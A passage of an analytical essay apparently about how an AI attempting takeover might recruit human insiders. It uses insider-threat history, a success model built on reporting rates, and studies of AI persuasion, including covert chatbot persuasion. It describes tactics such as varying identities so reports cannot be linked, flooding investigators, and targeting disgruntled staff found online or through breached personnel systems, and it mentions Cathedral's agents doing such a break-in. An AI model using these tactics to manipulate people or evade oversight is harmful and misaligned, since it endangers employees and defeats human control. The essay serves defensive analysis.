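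Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of involvement, but he was acquitted. The bank's rule was based on the assumption that two managers were unlikely to turn dishonest at once. It did little against thieves who coerced both of them, and vetting would not have helped either.

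Coercion has been rare among known spies, so it may work better for a one-night robbery than for years of spying. An AI without a body would also need accomplices to carry it out. But in some ways a takeover is more like a robbery than like spying, since the attacker needs the insider's help only once and doesn't have to keep their loyalty afterwards.

Known crimes by groups of insiders are not especially rare. They made up about 10 percent of the cases in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb, and the Russian security service said it had stopped them. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, and many nuclear sites plan for only one insider.

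But these groups mostly formed from the inside, among people who knew and trusted each other. An outsider would have to find the first member and then rely on that person to recruit the second, as John Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth. This is easier than persuading two strangers separately, but it gives the second person a chance to report the first.

### What reporting does to persistence

In the example of the 20 employees, a refusal costs the attacker nothing. At a hardened target, a refusal may be followed by a report. Suppose that each approach again has a 0.5 percent chance of success, and a further chance d that the employee reports it and security staff shut down the whole campaign. If neither happens, the attacker tries somebody else. With no limit on the number of people to try, the chance of eventual success is:

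P(success) = 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + d)

| Chance that an approach ends the campaign (d) | Success within 20 attempts | Success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 6.2 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |

Without reporting, going from 20 attempts to 200 raises the chance of success from under 10 percent to nearly two in three. With reporting, if one approach in five ends the campaign, the extra 180 attempts don't help, because the attacker will almost certainly never get to make them. Reporting can have this effect without being very good, and without employees being any better at resisting persuasion.

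The calculation depends on security staff acting on the reports they receive. If 40 percent of employees report an approach but the staff follow up only half of the reports, d is 20 percent. By the figures Joyce reports, DCSA has to dismiss about eight reports of suspicious contacts for every one it considers serious. Even a correct report can produce no result for years, as the one about Ana Montes did.

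Organisations can miss far more obvious warnings. Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, in 2009. Before the attack, two FBI-led teams each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign terrorist. Bunn and Sagan also describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it. Yemen later arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

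The most striking figure they cite comes from a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, but the organisation ignored it. The study could include only sabotage that took place, so it left out any case where a manager listened to a warning and prevented an attack. The figure shows that there are usually warnings before sabotage, but it isn't evidence that organisations usually ignore them or that reporting doesn't work.

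Shutting down one approach ends the whole campaign only if the defenders can connect it to the others. An attacker who uses a different name, story and account for each employee might lose one contact and keep the other 19. Then d is close to zero even if employees report diligently, and repeated attempts again improve the attacker's chance of success.

### How persuasive AI is

The 0.5 percent figure was invented for human attackers, and the rate might be much higher for an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI compares with skilled people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

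The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues they thought they could argue best and got paid time to research them. The best could win £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI for eight hours, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

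The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The truth of the claims seemed to make little difference.

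This result implies that an AI would be less persuasive when posing as a person. Receiving 300 well-organised words every few seconds should make the target suspicious. To avoid this, the AI would have to write like a human, which would make it about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. That is still very persuasive, and the AI could hold thousands of conversations at once.

A fourth experiment tested whether the AI could get people to take an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraising canvasser. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

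Most of these effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that won over an insider long before it needed help would therefore have to keep working on that person, and each message would add to the risk of discovery.

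The AI in these experiments also had the other person's full attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that attention. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

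The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money and added features to encourage such conversations. Even among users whose chatbot argued its position, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Some people also noticed the bias, and the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

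A more ruthless attacker might do better than the researchers, who told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that an AI assistant on a government network could quietly talk its users into anything. Influencing a specific decision that a user has asked about, such as which target to strike, may be much easier, because the subject comes up every time.

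Neither experiment involved people with security clearances, and nobody asked the participants to commit a crime. Giving away 21 pence differs from treason in kind, not only in scale, and most cleared employees would recognise what a stranger was asking for. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, while an engineer at a weapons laboratory can ignore the message. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that even a very persuasive AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to persuade.

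Greater persuasiveness helps most where winning over one person is enough. If an AI were three times as good as a human recruiter, as it was with donations, each of the 20 employees would have a 1.5 percent chance of going along. The chance of winning over at least one would rise from 9.5 to 26 percent. The chance of getting both members of an independent pair would rise ninefold, but only to about 0.2 percent.

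### Patience, scale and tailoring

An AI could be more patient than most intelligence services. Cuba waited years for Kendall Myers to find a job with access to secrets, and somebody had to manage him all that time. An AI could maintain a thousand such relationships for the cost of running the computers. But patience is less useful to an AI with a deadline, and an AI planning a takeover may have one, because its developers might replace it with a newer model, notice what it was doing or let a rival AI get ahead.

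Scale can both help and hurt the attacker. If each approach has a 20 percent chance of ending the campaign, it makes no difference whether the AI can send 200 messages or 200,000 unless it can keep defenders from linking them. It could vary its identities and style, or send so many messages that investigators could not keep up. If DCSA received ten times as many reports, its staff would need much more help or have to ignore most of them.

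Defenders can use AI for this as well. A model given every report might detect that engineers at 40 companies had all heard from consultants with the same unusual interest in one alloy, a pattern no single security officer could see. Defenders also have information the attacker lacks, such as what employees at other companies have reported. But the tools would have to catch an adversary trying to look like 40 unrelated people, and it isn't obvious which side would gain more from better AI.

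Tailoring may be the AI's biggest advantage. The 20 employees in the example had an average chance of helping of 0.5 percent. The average would be the same if 19 of them would never help and one resentful employee had a 10 percent chance of doing so. In that case, an attacker who approached them in random order, with each refusal carrying a 20 percent risk of ending the campaign, would have about a 2.5 percent chance of success. An attacker who could identify the resentful employee in advance would have a 10 percent chance with a single message.

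Most known spies volunteered, so some people need little persuading. An AI might find such people by reading what they post online, or by breaking into a personnel system, as Cathedral's agents did at Anthropic. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. An attacker who knew about such an event could time a message to follow it.

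Vetting directly counters this, but it has gaps. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian nuclear plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, and a check when he was hired would not have helped. Continuous vetting is better suited to catching changes that come after hiring, but a grievance against a manager may not appear in the records it searches.

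Employers can reduce the number of resentful staff as well as watch them. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, praise for good work and dealing with bosses who bully. They say such measures are neither difficult nor expensive, though they admit nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious crimes, such as stealing nuclear material. An AI could write a perfect message to an unhappy engineer, but it would have less resentment to exploit if the engineer's manager had already listened to the complaint.
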